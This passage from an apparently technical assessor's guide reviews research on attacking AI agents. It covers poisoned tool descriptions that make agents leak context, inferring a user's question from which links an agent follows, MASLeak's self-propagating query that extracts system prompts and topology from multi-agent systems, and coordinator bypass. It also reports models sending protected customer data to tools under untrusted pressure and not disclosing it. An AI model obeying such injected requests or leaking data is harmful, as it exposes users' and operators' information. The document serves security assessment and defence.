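Access control limited the attack more firmly. Zang and colleagues divided three sources into membership tiers and had the tool's code check the customer's account before each search. ToolSiphon recovered an average of 68.6% of the records within the account's tier and none above it. The lack of higher-tier records also suggests that the model wasn't recalling the test data, which are public, from its training. If it had been, it should have produced some of those records too.

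An instruction to refuse extraction requests was less effective, and reduced coverage of the health source only from 82% to 58%.

Many tools may lack access rules for particular users, records or fields. Zang and colleagues found no mention of such rules in the documentation of 2,600 of 4,626 knowledge tools (56.2%). In a separate review of code for the agent-building platform Dify, 560 of 735 tools (76.2%) had none. A service may still enforce these rules elsewhere, so an assessor should test with accounts at different access levels.

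### Context that leaves through a tool's arguments

A tool's supplier receives data each time an agent calls the tool. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) examined whether a tool's name and description could induce an agent to send more data than the task requires. It targeted the user's request, the conversation history and the list of installed tools.

The attack works only if the user has installed the malicious tool, the agent chooses it, the agent puts its context into the tool's arguments, and the tool's code sends those arguments to the attacker. Jia and colleagues focused on the agent's two decisions. The attacker needs to know which agent product the victim uses, but not the victim's tools or the model behind the agent.

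They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write names and descriptions for the tool. In each trial, a test agent received a simulated user's context with the malicious tool added. The reward was:

R = 0 if the agent did not choose the tool
R = 1 + (match between the arguments and the context) if it did

The match ranged from 0 to 1. For tool lists, it was the share of the user's real tools named in the arguments. Over 300 rounds, the model learned to write descriptions that made the tool seem relevant to any request and full context seem necessary for a correct result. The descriptions did not openly tell the agent to leak anything.

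The results for tool lists varied by model. Jia and colleagues measured leakage only when the agent chose the tool, so the last column below multiplies the leakage rate by how often the agent chose the tool, giving an average over all cases.

| Agent's model | Agent chose the tool | Real tools disclosed when chosen | Real tools disclosed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 87% | 49% |
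| GPT-5-mini | 66% | 92% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85% | 84% | 71% |

Some of the disclosed names were wrong. With Qwen3-8B, 76% of the tool names found in the arguments belonged to the user's real list. The true share may be lower, because Jia and colleagues searched only for names in two public datasets and would usually have missed any the model invented.

The attack was harder in a test on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the agent had 20 tools and chose the malicious one in 22 of 100 cases. When it did, the arguments it passed to the tool closely matched the conversation history, the data targeted in this test. Selection rates depend heavily on the setup. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (2025) reported success rates of 81 to 95% for an earlier method based on tool names and descriptions. When Jia and colleagues adapted that method to their own task, agents chose tools made with it in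 27 to 34% of cases.

Four detectors missed between 97 and 100% of ContextLeak's descriptions, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a tool is safe.

A legitimate tool can also receive more data than it should. Dong and colleagues gave five models the routine task of drafting the details of a product offer, and supplied an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The models could see these facts but were not authorised to send them to the tool. In most sessions, an untrusted note claimed that the offer needed them, for example for a compliance review. The researchers combined six levels of pressure with four levels of privacy policy and ran each combination once per model, for 120 sessions in total.

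The models put at least one protected fact into the tool's arguments in 60 sessions. They disclosed an average of 3.25 of the four facts in those sessions. Leaks occurred in 20 of the 30 sessions with no stated restriction and in 40 of the 90 with one, including 8 of the 30 under the strictest policy. Under that policy, the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions.

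These figures come from a single task whose output format had fields for the protected facts, which probably encouraged the models to fill them in. The researchers captured the arguments locally and sent nothing to an outside service. The study is too small to rank the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, with leaks in 5 of 24 sessions, but only 14 of its responses contained arguments the researchers could read.

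The models' replies did not reliably show what they had sent. In 26 sessions, the DeepSeek models leaked data and the researchers' text search found no admission of an exception to the policy. A tester therefore has to read the arguments of each tool call and check every value against the call's purpose and destination.

### What a visited website can infer

Websites can often detect that a visitor is an agent. *A Whole New World* (2025) lists several signs, including a browser property that automation software sets, traces of browser extensions and forms that are filled in instantly. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students on a test website. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from the students and from one another. Some agents pasted text while others typed it, and some jumped to a button without moving the mouse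 across the page. The paper's classifier detected all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, a web security company, detected one.

A service that an agent connects to can sometimes identify the harness as well. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (*Say Shibboleth*, 2026) built decoy services to identify agents that carry out cyberattacks. A decoy can delay a reply to find the harness's time limit, return a fake password to test whether the harness masks it before the model reads it, and record whether calls arrive one at a time or together. Each result rules out some harnesses. The method identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs, and a related test identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time. An outsider could use the same signals against a legitimate agent. If the agent's harness is open source, identifying it also reveals the built-in tools,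 but not any the operator has added.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) presents SNOOP, an attack that infers what the user asked for rather than which tools the agent has. The attacker plants a reference link to their site on a page the agent will read. The site offers several links on different topics. The agent follows the one most relevant to its task, and the site records which link it requested.

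In Liang and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent why influenza can be deadlier than COVID-19 in children. The site first offers clinical outcomes and biological mechanisms, and the agent chooses mechanisms. The site then offers immune response and pathogenesis, and the agent chooses immune response. These choices reveal much of the user's question to the site, even though the agent never sends it.

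A choice among k links can convey at most log₂ k bits, or 2 bits for four links. Four successive choices could in principle distinguish 4⁴ = 256 topics. Liang and colleagues compared link choice with five other signals, including the number, order and timing of requests. Link choice was the most reliable, with 93.8% accuracy for four links, compared with 58.6% for timing. Offering 16 links cut accuracy to 50%, so SNOOP starts with broad topics and narrows them over several pages. It stores its progress, and goes back a step or switches topic if the agent stops following links.

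The researchers tested four agents with three models each on 500 questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and on 378 turns of conversation from 26 invented users. They scored SNOOP's inferences by F1, which combines the share that were correct with the share of correct items that SNOOP inferred. F1 averaged 0.89 for the concepts in the StackExchange questions and 0.80 for the users' profiles. These averages exclude the 6% of attempts on the questions and 17% on the conversations in which SNOOP could not decode a path.

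A control test showed that the information came from the agents' choices. For Codex with GPT-5.5, counting failures as zero, SNOOP scored 0.81 on the questions. When the researchers replaced the agent's choices with random ones, the score fell to 0.10.

The setup favoured the attacker in one respect, because Liang and colleagues ran the tests on a stored copy of the web and planted links on 2,600 pages that the agents had visited early in trial runs. A real attacker would have to get a link onto a page that the victim's agent reads. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) describes how someone watching the network can infer a research agent's prompt from the sequence of sites it visits. That observer needs access to the agent's traffic but doesn't need to plant a link.

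Four existing defences against injection lowered SNOOP's F1 by at most 0.03, because the agent is supposed to follow relevant links. Liang and colleagues propose fetching every link on a page and letting the agent choose among local copies. This reduced F1 to 0.39 for both questions and profiles, but required more than four times as many page fetches. The site still received requests for nearly all the relevant topics, but the requests no longer revealed which ones the agent was looking for.

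### What to record for each tool

An assessor should record what is visible about each tool, who can see it, and what they could do with that knowledge. The table shows this for the shop's assistant, with two more tools added.

| Tool | What is visible, and to whom | What it would permit |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Customers see order numbers and dates in answers | Reading a stranger's orders, if the code doesn't check the account |
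| Refund | Customers learn that it needs an order number and an amount | Taking money, if only the prompt sets the limit |
| Help-page search | Customers see passages and document names | Copying every page that the account can reach |
| Delivery tracker from another company | The supplier sees every argument | Collecting addresses or conversation history |
| Web reader | Visited sites see which pages the agent requests, and when | Inferring the customer's question, or returning injected text |

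Each entry should also give the tool's arguments, where their values come from and which other tools use its output. The assessor should note whether the evidence is a log entry, an effect that only a real tool could have produced, or just the agent's description. The assessor can then compare the inventory with the owner's list to see which tools the inventory missed and which the agent invented. A tool missing from the inventory isn't necessarily hidden, since the test questions may never have given the agent a reason to call it.

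## Recovering the structure of a fixed multi-agent system

The tools in an inventory may belong to several agents, and a customer who sees one question box cannot tell how many. The research service described earlier has a coordinator, a searcher, a writer and a checker. An attacker planning a multi-step injection needs to know that only the searcher reads the web and that its findings must pass through the writer to reach the report, which a list of the service's tools would not show.

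Wang, Wang and colleagues (*MASLeak*, USENIX Security 2026) tested whether a customer can recover this structure through the public interface. Their attack, also called MASLeak, has five targets: the number of agents, the topology, and each agent's system prompt (which sets its role and limits), task instructions (which tell it what to do with its input), and tools.

The attacker can send text to the first agent and read the last agent's output, but knows only the service's general purpose. Each agent receives output only from the agents directly before it, and the topology is the same for every request.

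### Why probes made for one agent stop there

An attacker can probe a chatbot by asking for its system prompt and reading the reply. In a chain of agents, the first agent's reply goes to the second agent, which uses it as material for its own task. If a search agent sent its system prompt and some findings to a writing agent, the writing agent would probably leave the prompt out of the report. The later agents would disclose nothing either, because the probe doesn't reach them unless the first agent repeats it.

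Attacks with other goals face the same obstacle. Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, tried two attacks on three multi-agent systems. Neither ever succeeded, though both had worked in 37 to 77% of attempts on single agents operating a computer. In one case a deceptive pop-up influenced the browsing agent, but the instruction did not spread to the agents after it. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because clicking a malicious pop-up could count as success on a single agent, while success in the multi-agent test meant a harmful action such as deleting a file.

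### The probability that a disclosure reaches the output

Wang and colleagues divide an extraction into three events, all of which must happen:

P(extraction) = P(probe reaches the agent) × P(agent discloses) × P(disclosure survives to the output)

The second probability assumes that the probe has reached the agent, and the third that the agent has also disclosed the information. With these conditions, the formula is the chain rule of probability. The preprint *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) omits the conditions, which is correct only if the events are independent. They probably aren't, since an agent that passes on a probe may also be more likely to answer it.

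Suppose a service has four agents in a chain. Each discloses its system prompt with probability 0.8 if the probe reaches it, and each of the three hand-overs preserves the probe and any earlier disclosures with probability 0.9. The probe reaches the first agent directly, but that agent's disclosure has to survive three hand-overs, so the probability of extracting its prompt is 0.8 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.58. The probability is the same for the last agent, because the probe has to survive three hand-overs to reach it, but its disclosure doesn't have to survive any.

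The result changes if the agents shorten what they pass on. If each hand-over still preserves the probe 90% of the time but keeps a disclosure only 60% of the time, the probability for the first agent falls to 0.8 × 0.6³ = 0.17.

| Agent | Hand-overs for the probe | Hand-overs for the disclosure | Extraction if both survive at 0.9 | Extraction if disclosures survive at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
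| First | 0 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In this example, the prompt of the agent that the customer writes to directly is the hardest to recover.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of having agents summarise long messages before passing them on, although they did not estimate the three probabilities. Summarising reduced the share of task instructions that MASLeak recovered word for word from 73% to 43%, and the share of system prompts from 62% to 55%. Filtering out messages that did not fit a predefined form had a similar effect.

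### How the query is built

MASLeak's query has a part for each factor in the formula. To get a disclosure, it requests the agent's name and one kind of information, such as its tools. To help the disclosure survive, it includes a fixed layout in which each agent adds a record, and an invented example that suits the service's field. A language model writes these examples from public descriptions of similar services. To reach the later agents, the query instructs each agent to pass on the whole request with the records collected so far. Wang and colleagues compare this to a computer worm, which copies itself from one machine to the next.

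The attacker counts the distinct names in the final output to get the number of agents. To infer the topology, MASLeak first assumes that the agents form a chain in the order of their records. It then corrects the chain using each agent's answer about which agent came before it.

MASLeak needed the invented example, scoring below 0.35 on every measure without one. One example worked best, and adding more cluttered the messages and lowered the scores. The wording of the request for information mattered much less. Requests written by people scored 0.771 overall, and those written by a language model scored 0.767.

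### Repeated runs and voting

Agents may report tools or other agents that don't exist, so MASLeak sends several different queries and keeps what the outputs have in common. For example, if three runs list the search agent's tools as "web search and a calculator", "web search and email", and "web search", MASLeak would keep web search and discard the calculator and email, which each appear only once.

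Voting filters out most random inventions. If each run has an independent 20% chance of inventing a particular tool, that tool will appear in at least two of three runs only 10% of the time. But if the model invents the same tool in 90% of runs, the tool will pass the vote 97% of the time, so, as with JustAsk, agreement between answers does not prove that they are true.

Voting can also remove real information. In the example above, the first agent's prompt had a 17% chance of surviving each run. It would appear in at least one of three runs 43% of the time, but in two or more only 8% of the time. An assessor should therefore keep a record of anything that appeared only once and check it against the owner's files.

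MASLeak needed 8.7 queries per system on average, and nearly all extractions took less than 11 seconds. If those queries cover all five targets, there are fewer than two per target, which leaves few responses to vote on.

The reconnaissance method in *Don't Trust Your Upstream* also settles conflicts by majority vote. It then has a language model fill obvious gaps in the map with plausible roles and links. An assessor who uses such a method should mark these additions as guesses.

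### Scoring a recovered system

Wang and colleagues used a different measure for each kind of target:

- **Prompts and task instructions.** Semantic similarity compares the embeddings of the real and recovered texts, as in the tests of JustAsk. A stricter measure, exact match, counts a success only if the recovered text contains the whole of the real one, ignoring punctuation.
- **Tools.** The score is 1 if the attacker identifies the right tool and 0 otherwise.
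- **Number of agents.** F1 penalises both missing and invented agents. If an extraction from the research service finds the coordinator, searcher and writer but replaces the checker with an invented editor, three of its four agents are right and it has found three of the four real ones. F1 is 0.75, even though the count is correct.
- **Topology.** Graph edit similarity measures how few changes would turn the recovered graph into the real one.

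The overall extraction rate is the unweighted average of seven scores: similarity and exact match for system prompts, the same two for task instructions, and one score each for tools, number of agents and topology. Prompts and instructions therefore carry four-sevenths of the weight.

For graph edit similarity, Wang and colleagues divide the number of changes by the largest possible number and subtract the result from 1. Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion*, give a more explicit version:

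similarity = 1 − d(G, H) / (d(G, Z) + d(H, Z))

G and H are the two graphs, Z is an empty graph, and d is the number of edits that turn one graph into another. In the simplest count, adding or removing an agent or a link is one edit. If the research service is a plain chain of four agents and three links, its graph is seven edits from an empty graph. A recovered graph with an extra link from the coordinator to the writer is eight edits from an empty graph and one from the real graph, so it scores 1 − 1/(7 + 8) = 0.93. A recovered graph that misses the checker and its link is five edits from an empty graph and two from the real graph, so it scores 1 − 2/(7 + 5) = 0.83.

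Cheung and colleagues warn that their measure does not depend on which agent is which. If the extraction reversed the order of the four agents, it would still score 1 because the graph would still be a chain of four, even though every link would be wrong. It is unclear from the definition in *MASLeak* whether agents have to match by name. An assessor who has the real topology should check each link separately and list those that the extraction missed, invented or reversed.

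### Results on 810 synthetic systems

Wang and colleagues generated 810 multi-agent systems for 30 tasks in software, finance and medicine. They used AutoAgents, a framework in which one language model plans the agents' roles and another checks the plan. Each system had three to six agents and drew on a pool of 21 publicly available tools. The topologies were chains, stars, trees, random graphs and complete graphs, in which every agent passes its output to all later ones. They ran each experiment three times on each of four models, with output randomness set to its minimum.

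| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts, similarity | 0.728 | 0.853 | 0.775 | 0.723 |
| System prompts, exact match | 0.573 | 0.724 | 0.597 | 0.523 |
| Task instructions, similarity | 0.760 | 0.890 | 0.727 | 0.846 |
| Task instructions, exact match | 0.644 | 0.802 | 0.598 | 0.665 |
| Tools | 0.352 | 0.567 | 0.711 | 0.442 |
| Number of agents, F1 | 0.944 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
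| Topology, graph edit similarity | 0.868 | 0.904 | 0.890 | 0.887 |
| Overall extraction rate | 0.696 | 0.818 | 0.755 | 0.725 |

The paper's abstract reports higher figures, with MASLeak's average success at 87% for the two kinds of text and 92% for the architecture "in most cases". The 87% matches the average of the two similarity scores (0.853 and 0.890) for GPT-4o, the most vulnerable of the four models, so it doesn't mean that 87% of extractions succeeded. MASLeak recovered 52 to 72% of system prompts exactly, depending on the model. The 92% is closer to the results in the table, where topology averages 0.89 across the models and the number of agents 0.98.

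Exact match may be too strict a measure of an attack's success, because an attacker can still use a prompt with a few words missing. In one published example, the recovered prompt of a stock analyst agent lacked only its last sentence, about impressing customers, but would fail the exact-match test. Similarity scores can be too lenient, since a text that reverses a rule can still score highly.

Most of the shortfall came from extractions that failed completely. When Wang and colleagues counted only the successful extractions from GPT-4o, the similarity of system prompts rose from 0.853 to 0.991 and the tool score from 0.567 to 1. An attacker can often recognise a failure because the expected record is missing from the output.

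The test's design also raised the tool scores. MASLeak compares each recovered tool name with the descriptions in a known pool and chooses the closest match. Wang and colleagues targeted only public tools, because an attacker cannot properly rebuild a private one. A refund function that a shop wrote for itself, for example, would not be in the pool.

Results also varied widely between topologies, which the averages don't show. With GPT-4o, MASLeak recovered about 91% of system prompts exactly from chains and 90% from complete graphs, but only 47% from trees and random graphs. Wang and colleagues attribute the result for complete graphs to the amount of information that flows between the agents. Based on the formula, a more specific reason may be that every agent in a complete graph is directly connected to the last one, so a disclosure can reach it in a single hand-over. At 60% survival per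 hand-over, extraction from the first of four agents would have a 48% chance of succeeding by the direct route, compared with 17% in a chain.

Complete graphs also show that graph edit similarity can be high even when many links are missing. A complete graph of four agents has six links. By the formula in *Illusion*, a chain of the same agents, which has only three of those links, scores 0.82 against it. MASLeak scored between 0.77 and 0.84 on complete graphs with every model. If MASLeak's measure works similarly, these scores don't show that it recovered any links beyond the chain it assumes at the start.

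### How much an attacker could guess

A language model might guess much of a system's design from its purpose, since a software service, for example, is likely to have one agent that writes code and another that tests it. Wang and colleagues asked a model to infer each design from the task description alone. They compared its guesses with the results of MASLeak and several older attacks on a subset of the systems running GPT-4o-mini.

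| Measure | Guess only | Best older attack | MASLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts, similarity | 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.755 |
| System prompts, exact match | 0 | 0 | 0.623 |
| Tools | 0.146 | 0.075 | 0.413 |
| Number of agents, F1 | 0.371 | 0.162 | 0.959 |
| Topology | 0.427 | 0.097 | 0.902 |
| Overall extraction rate | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.743 |

This comparison is good evidence that MASLeak recovers real information, because MASLeak produced the exact system prompt in 62% of cases and guessing never did. The tests of JustAsk had no such control. However, guessing alone can achieve part of each structural score, since a model that had never contacted the system scored 0.427 for topology.

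The older attacks did worse than guessing, even though Wang and colleagues had added instructions to pass the probe and the answers from agent to agent. They attribute the failure to generic wording that did not suit the agents' roles.

The researchers also rebuilt the systems from the recovered designs and ran them on the same tasks. The copies' outputs had an average similarity of 0.93 to the originals', and GPT-5, acting as a judge, gave both similar marks. For systems using GPT-4o, for example, the originals scored 3.94 out of 5 and the copies 3.82. These results are limited evidence of theft, because two systems that use the same model for the same task may produce similar work anyway. The paper doesn't report the same comparison for systems built from guessed designs.

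### CrewAI and Coze applications

Wang and colleagues also tested 20 applications on two real platforms. Ten were official examples for CrewAI, a framework for building multi-agent systems. The researchers ran local copies of these with the internals hidden and could check the results against the public designs. The overall extraction rate for the ten was 0.792. It was at least 0.80 for nine of them and 0.227 for the other, which writes screenplays. For two recruitment applications, MASLeak recovered every task instruction exactly but none of the tools.

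The other ten applications ran on Coze, a commercial platform that hides its applications' designs. The researchers could not check an extraction from a stranger's application, and for ethical reasons they chose not to attack any. So they recruited experts to build ten applications modelled on popular ones, without telling them how the attack worked. MASLeak's overall extraction rate was 0.814. It recovered one application, a financial planner, perfectly on every measure, but scored only 0.472 on a tool for recording medical symptoms.

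The attack worked on Coze despite the platform's concealment, but the experiment didn't measure how often it would work against a company that had tried to protect its own product. The tested applications also copied the chain structure typical of popular Coze applications. MASLeak starts by assuming a chain, which probably helped it reach a topology score of 0.975.

### Defences

Wang and colleagues tested three defences that change an agent's prompt. One warns the agent about attempts to alter its task, another repeats the task after the incoming text, and the third puts delimiters around the incoming text. They tested each defence in two setups, one applying it to every agent and the other only to the first.

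| Defence | Overall extraction rate, every agent | Overall extraction rate, first agent only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| Warning | 0.454 | 0.640 |
| Repeated task | 0.481 | 0.651 |
| Delimiters | 0.498 | 0.682 |

The formula helps explain why protecting every agent worked better. Suppose a defence lowers the chance of surviving a hand-over from 0.9 to 0.7. In the four-agent chain, protecting one hand-over reduces the probability of extraction from 0.58 to 0.45, and protecting all three reduces it to 0.27.

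None of the defences came close to stopping the attack. With the warning on every agent, MASLeak still recovered 29% of system prompts exactly, and its F1 score for the number of agents was 0.671. Wang and colleagues do not report adapting the attack to the defences, so an attacker who did so might recover more.

Protecting every agent also increased the average response time by a factor of 2.1. As for the effect on the quality of the work, Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found a drop of more than 20%. They say their own observations agree, but give no figure.

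Detection worked poorly too. One method tells an agent to repeat a fixed phrase and ignore the text that follows, and treats failure as a sign of an attack. When used across the system, it caught 26.6% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 4.7% of harmless inputs. Another method looks for text that is unusually hard for a language model to predict. It did only somewhat better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.71.

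*WebWeaver* (Xiong, Wu et al., 2026) argues that simple keyword filters can easily stop attacks that ask agents for their identities. MASLeak needs the agents' names to count the agents and infer the topology, and such a filter could block its requests for them. But MASLeak worked about equally well with differently worded requests, so a filter tuned to one wording may miss others.

Other researchers have tried to hide the topology instead. *Illusion* adds fake links between agents and sends fake messages along them. This reduced the F1 for recovered links from over 0.87 to 0.62 against an attack that infers links from the agents' messages. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agents work over their real links but alters what outsiders see to suggest a false topology. Both defences are designed for attacks that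 infer links from the content of messages, and neither would hide a system prompt that an agent discloses.

### Which systems the results cover

The four main models date from 2024, but the attack also worked on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model, with an overall extraction rate of 0.788. Wang and colleagues report that more capable models were generally more vulnerable, as earlier studies had found, and GPT-4o did disclose more than GPT-4o-mini. But among the attack's worst failures, safety refusals occurred mainly in GPT-4o, while weaker models tended to lose the information before it reached the output. Developers have since trained models to resist injected instructions, so these results can't show how vulnerable the models of late 2026 are.

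The test settings also favoured the attacker. At the highest randomness setting tested, the overall rate fell from 0.743 to 0.651. Extraction became gradually less successful as the number of agents rose from three to six. Wang and colleagues found that over 85% of the systems they examined in four popular frameworks were within this range, but they did not test larger systems.

The study leaves out systems in which a central orchestrator decides during each run which agent to call next, so it would not cover the research service if the coordinator worked this way. The study's graphs also contain no loops, so they could not represent the checker returning a draft to the writer. In a service whose workflow changes with each task, two runs may show different real links, and a vote across the runs could delete both.

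## Inferring the structure when agents do not describe it or when it changes

MASLeak works only if agents give their names and identify the agent before them. *CIA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Communication Inference Attack, which requires neither. It infers which agents are linked from how similar their outputs are.

An agent tends to reuse terms, figures and plans from the messages other agents send it. Suppose the research service's searcher finds that a drug reduced relapses by 12%, and the same figure appears in the writer's draft. The searcher probably passes its output to the writer, since an agent working alone would be less likely to arrive at that figure.

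A customer sees only the final answer, so the attacker first has to get the other agents' outputs into it. In CIA, the attacker writes a query instructing each agent to pass on the outputs it received and add its own. The agents never describe themselves, but the attack still depends on them following the attacker's instructions. Wu and colleagues recovered between 87% and 96% of the agents' outputs, and the systems solved their tasks about as accurately as usual.

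### Separating links from shared subject matter

Similar outputs are weak evidence of a link between two agents, because agents that work on the same task and often use the same model may write similar text without ever communicating. CIA therefore trains two small networks on the outputs' embeddings. One extracts what all the outputs have in common, and the other extracts what is left. The training penalises overlap between the two parts and requires that together they can reconstruct the original embedding. CIA also uses GPT-5 to identify, from the outputs, the three links it is most confident about, which serve as training examples.

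CIA then infers a link from agent i to agent j if

Sim(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ 0.5 and i's output comes before j's

where z is the part of each embedding that remains after removing what the outputs share. Similarity has no direction, so the order of the outputs supplies it.

Wu and colleagues tested CIA on systems that three automatic design methods had generated for general knowledge, maths and programming tasks. The systems averaged between three and seven agents. CIA's AUC for telling real links from absent ones averaged 0.87 and ranged from 0.76 to 0.99. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.40 and 0.75 when they judged the links directly from the same outputs. Without the step that removes shared content, CIA's AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.63.

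An attacker who knows the agents' order could often beat CIA by guessing that each agent passes its output to all later ones. For school maths problems, one design method produced systems with five agents and an average of 8.2 links, out of a maximum of ten in a system without loops. The guess would include every real link, and 82% of the guessed links would be real, for an F1 of about 0.90, compared with 0.77 for CIA. By the same calculation, the guess would beat CIA in most of the 12 combinations of design method and dataset. CIA did clearly better on one set of general knowledge systems, which had only about 9 of 21 possible links. It scored 0.78 there, while the guess would score 0.60.

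Cheung and colleagues provide better evidence for the method. They tested it on chains, trees and stars, where most possible links are absent. CIA's best F1 was over 0.87, before their fake links reduced it. However, they gave the attacker the agents' messages, so they tested the inference but not the step of getting the outputs into the final answer.

### What it costs to hide the links

He and colleagues show outsiders a false topology, which lowered CIA's AUC to between 0.64 and 0.68 on systems from one design method. Warnings and delimiters left the AUC between 0.70 and 0.81. Cheung and colleagues object that the false topology works only if the operator can rewrite everything the attacker sees, and would fail if the real messages leaked another way.

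The researchers' own defence adds fake links. Three of them reduced CIA's F1 by 30% and used about 1,000 extra tokens. Going from three to six used another 1,000 tokens and reduced F1 by only a further 16%. In 16 of 18 settings, the researchers could rule out a loss of more than five percentage points in task accuracy. In the other two, accuracy fell by about two points, but the results varied too much to rule out a larger loss. Attackers who first tried to remove the fake messages did worse, with an F1 of about 0.50 instead of 0.63, because they also removed real ones.

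*WebWeaver*, by Xiong and colleagues, assumes a different attacker, who controls one agent inside the system. A university might be in this position if its agent joined a project with other institutions. The attack identifies which agents sent the messages that this agent receives, then estimates the rest of the topology from there. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a customer could learn.

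### Reaching a sub-agent behind a coordinator

In many systems, a coordinator reads each request and chooses a sub-agent to handle it. This makes it harder to probe a particular agent, because the coordinator may send the request to a different one or reword it first.

*Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ReMAS, a system that tries to recover the system prompt of a chosen sub-agent. It uses two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, each trained for a different job. One rewrites existing extraction requests to make the sub-agent more likely to disclose its prompt. The other writes text around the request, intended to make the coordinator choose that sub-agent and forward the request largely unchanged.

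The reward for the rewriting model compares the sub-agent's reply y with its real system prompt s:

R = ½ · (1 − edits / length of the longer text) + ½ · exp(−3 · |length of y − length of s| / length of s)

The first term counts the words that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one text into the other. The second penalises replies of the wrong length. If the real prompt has 100 words and the reply contains 80 of them in the right order and nothing else, the terms are 0.80 and 0.55, and R is 0.67. The other model's reward uses the same formula to compare the request that model was given with the text the coordinator forwarded, but is zero if the coordinator chose the wrong sub-agent.

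An outsider could not calculate these rewards for a real service, because they depend on the real prompt, the coordinator's choice and the forwarded text. Jia and colleagues trained on their own substitute systems, where they could see all three. In the tests, the attacker saw only final replies but knew the target's name or general function.

Each test coordinator had three sub-agents to choose from. ReMAS reached the intended sub-agent in at least 98% of cases for all seven types tested. It recovered the system prompt in 62% of cases for search agents and 89% for coding and music agents, with the other types in between. The best older method reached the intended sub-agent in 52 to 73% of cases and recovered the prompt in 14 to 28%.

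Those results are for systems running Qwen3-8B, the model used in the substitute systems. On four other open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, ReMAS still reached the right sub-agent about 99% of the time, but recovered the prompt in only 48 to 64% of cases. GPT-4o wrote both the training and test prompts, which may also have made the test easier. The experiments don't show how well the attack would work on the much larger models in commercial services.

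The sub-agent's reply also went straight to the user, so no later agent could remove or alter a disclosed prompt, as one could in the research service. An assessor with access to the owner's logs can measure the stages separately by recording which sub-agent the coordinator called, what text it forwarded, what the sub-agent disclosed and how much of that reached the user.

### Workflows created for a single task

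Some agents design a new workflow for each task, so there is no single topology to recover. A coding agent might fix a spelling mistake alone, but start one sub-agent to search the code and another to run tests when tracing a crash. In *Agent Harness Distillation*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover these temporary workflows and use them to copy the harness that produces them.

Cui and colleagues tested three agents (Claude Code, Hermes and Oh-My-Pi), each with GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4. The attacker can choose the model but sees only the agent's final answers. Users who run such agents can often read local logs, but Cui and colleagues expect providers to restrict this. They note that a version of OpenAI's Codex already encrypts the tasks its main agent gives to sub-agents.

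Their probe is text added to an ordinary task. It encourages the agent to use sub-agents and tools, and asks it to describe its workflow after finishing. Unlike CIA, this attack relies on the agent's own account. The probe may also change the workflow that the attacker wants to learn about.

Cui and colleagues therefore divide the total error into two parts:

ε = D(h, h′) + D(h′, ĥ)

Here h is the workflow for the ordinary task, h′ is the workflow when the probe is present, and ĥ is the attacker's reconstruction. D measures the difference between two workflows. The first part is the change the probe causes, and the second is the error in reading the answer.

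Suppose the ordinary workflow has a searcher and a writer, the probe causes the agent to add a checker, and the answer doesn't mention the checker. If each missing or extra agent counts as one error, the probe introduces one error and the answer introduces another, for a total of 2. But the two errors cancel out, so the reconstruction matches the ordinary workflow exactly. The sum is therefore better understood as an upper limit on how far the reconstruction can be from the ordinary workflow.

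The researchers measured agreement between workflows in four ways. The averages below cover all six combinations of agent and model. The averages for clean visibility and probe perturbation equal 100% minus the published rates of omission and contradiction.

| Metric | What it compares | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Clean visibility | An ordinary answer and the workflow that produced it | 37% |
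| Injected fidelity | The reconstruction and the workflow with the probe | 83% |
| Clean transfer | The reconstruction and the workflow without the probe | 48% |
| Probe perturbation | The workflows with and without the probe | 44% |

The agents described what they had just done fairly accurately, but they had often acted differently from how they would have without the probe. Cui and colleagues conclude that the probe left the workflow "substantially consistent", which is hard to reconcile with 44% agreement. Agreement ranged from 31% for Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4 to 70% for Oh-My-Pi with the same model. Some of the difference may be normal variation between runs, and comparing pairs of runs without the probe would show how much. Either way, interpreting the answers more accurately would do little to help an attacker recover the ordinary workflow.

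### Voting and refining a copy

Agent Harness Distillation (AHD) votes in two stages, because a single vote across all runs could delete real parts of a changing workflow. It first repeats each task and keeps the details that appear in more than half of the runs. It then builds a general design from the details that appear in a large enough share of the tasks.

For example, suppose an attacker runs ten tasks three times each, and a detail must appear in half of the tasks to enter the general design. A planner that passes the first vote on eight tasks is included, but a database agent that appears in every run of only two tasks is left out, even though it may be real. AHD also keeps the results for each task, so it can restore the database agent later.

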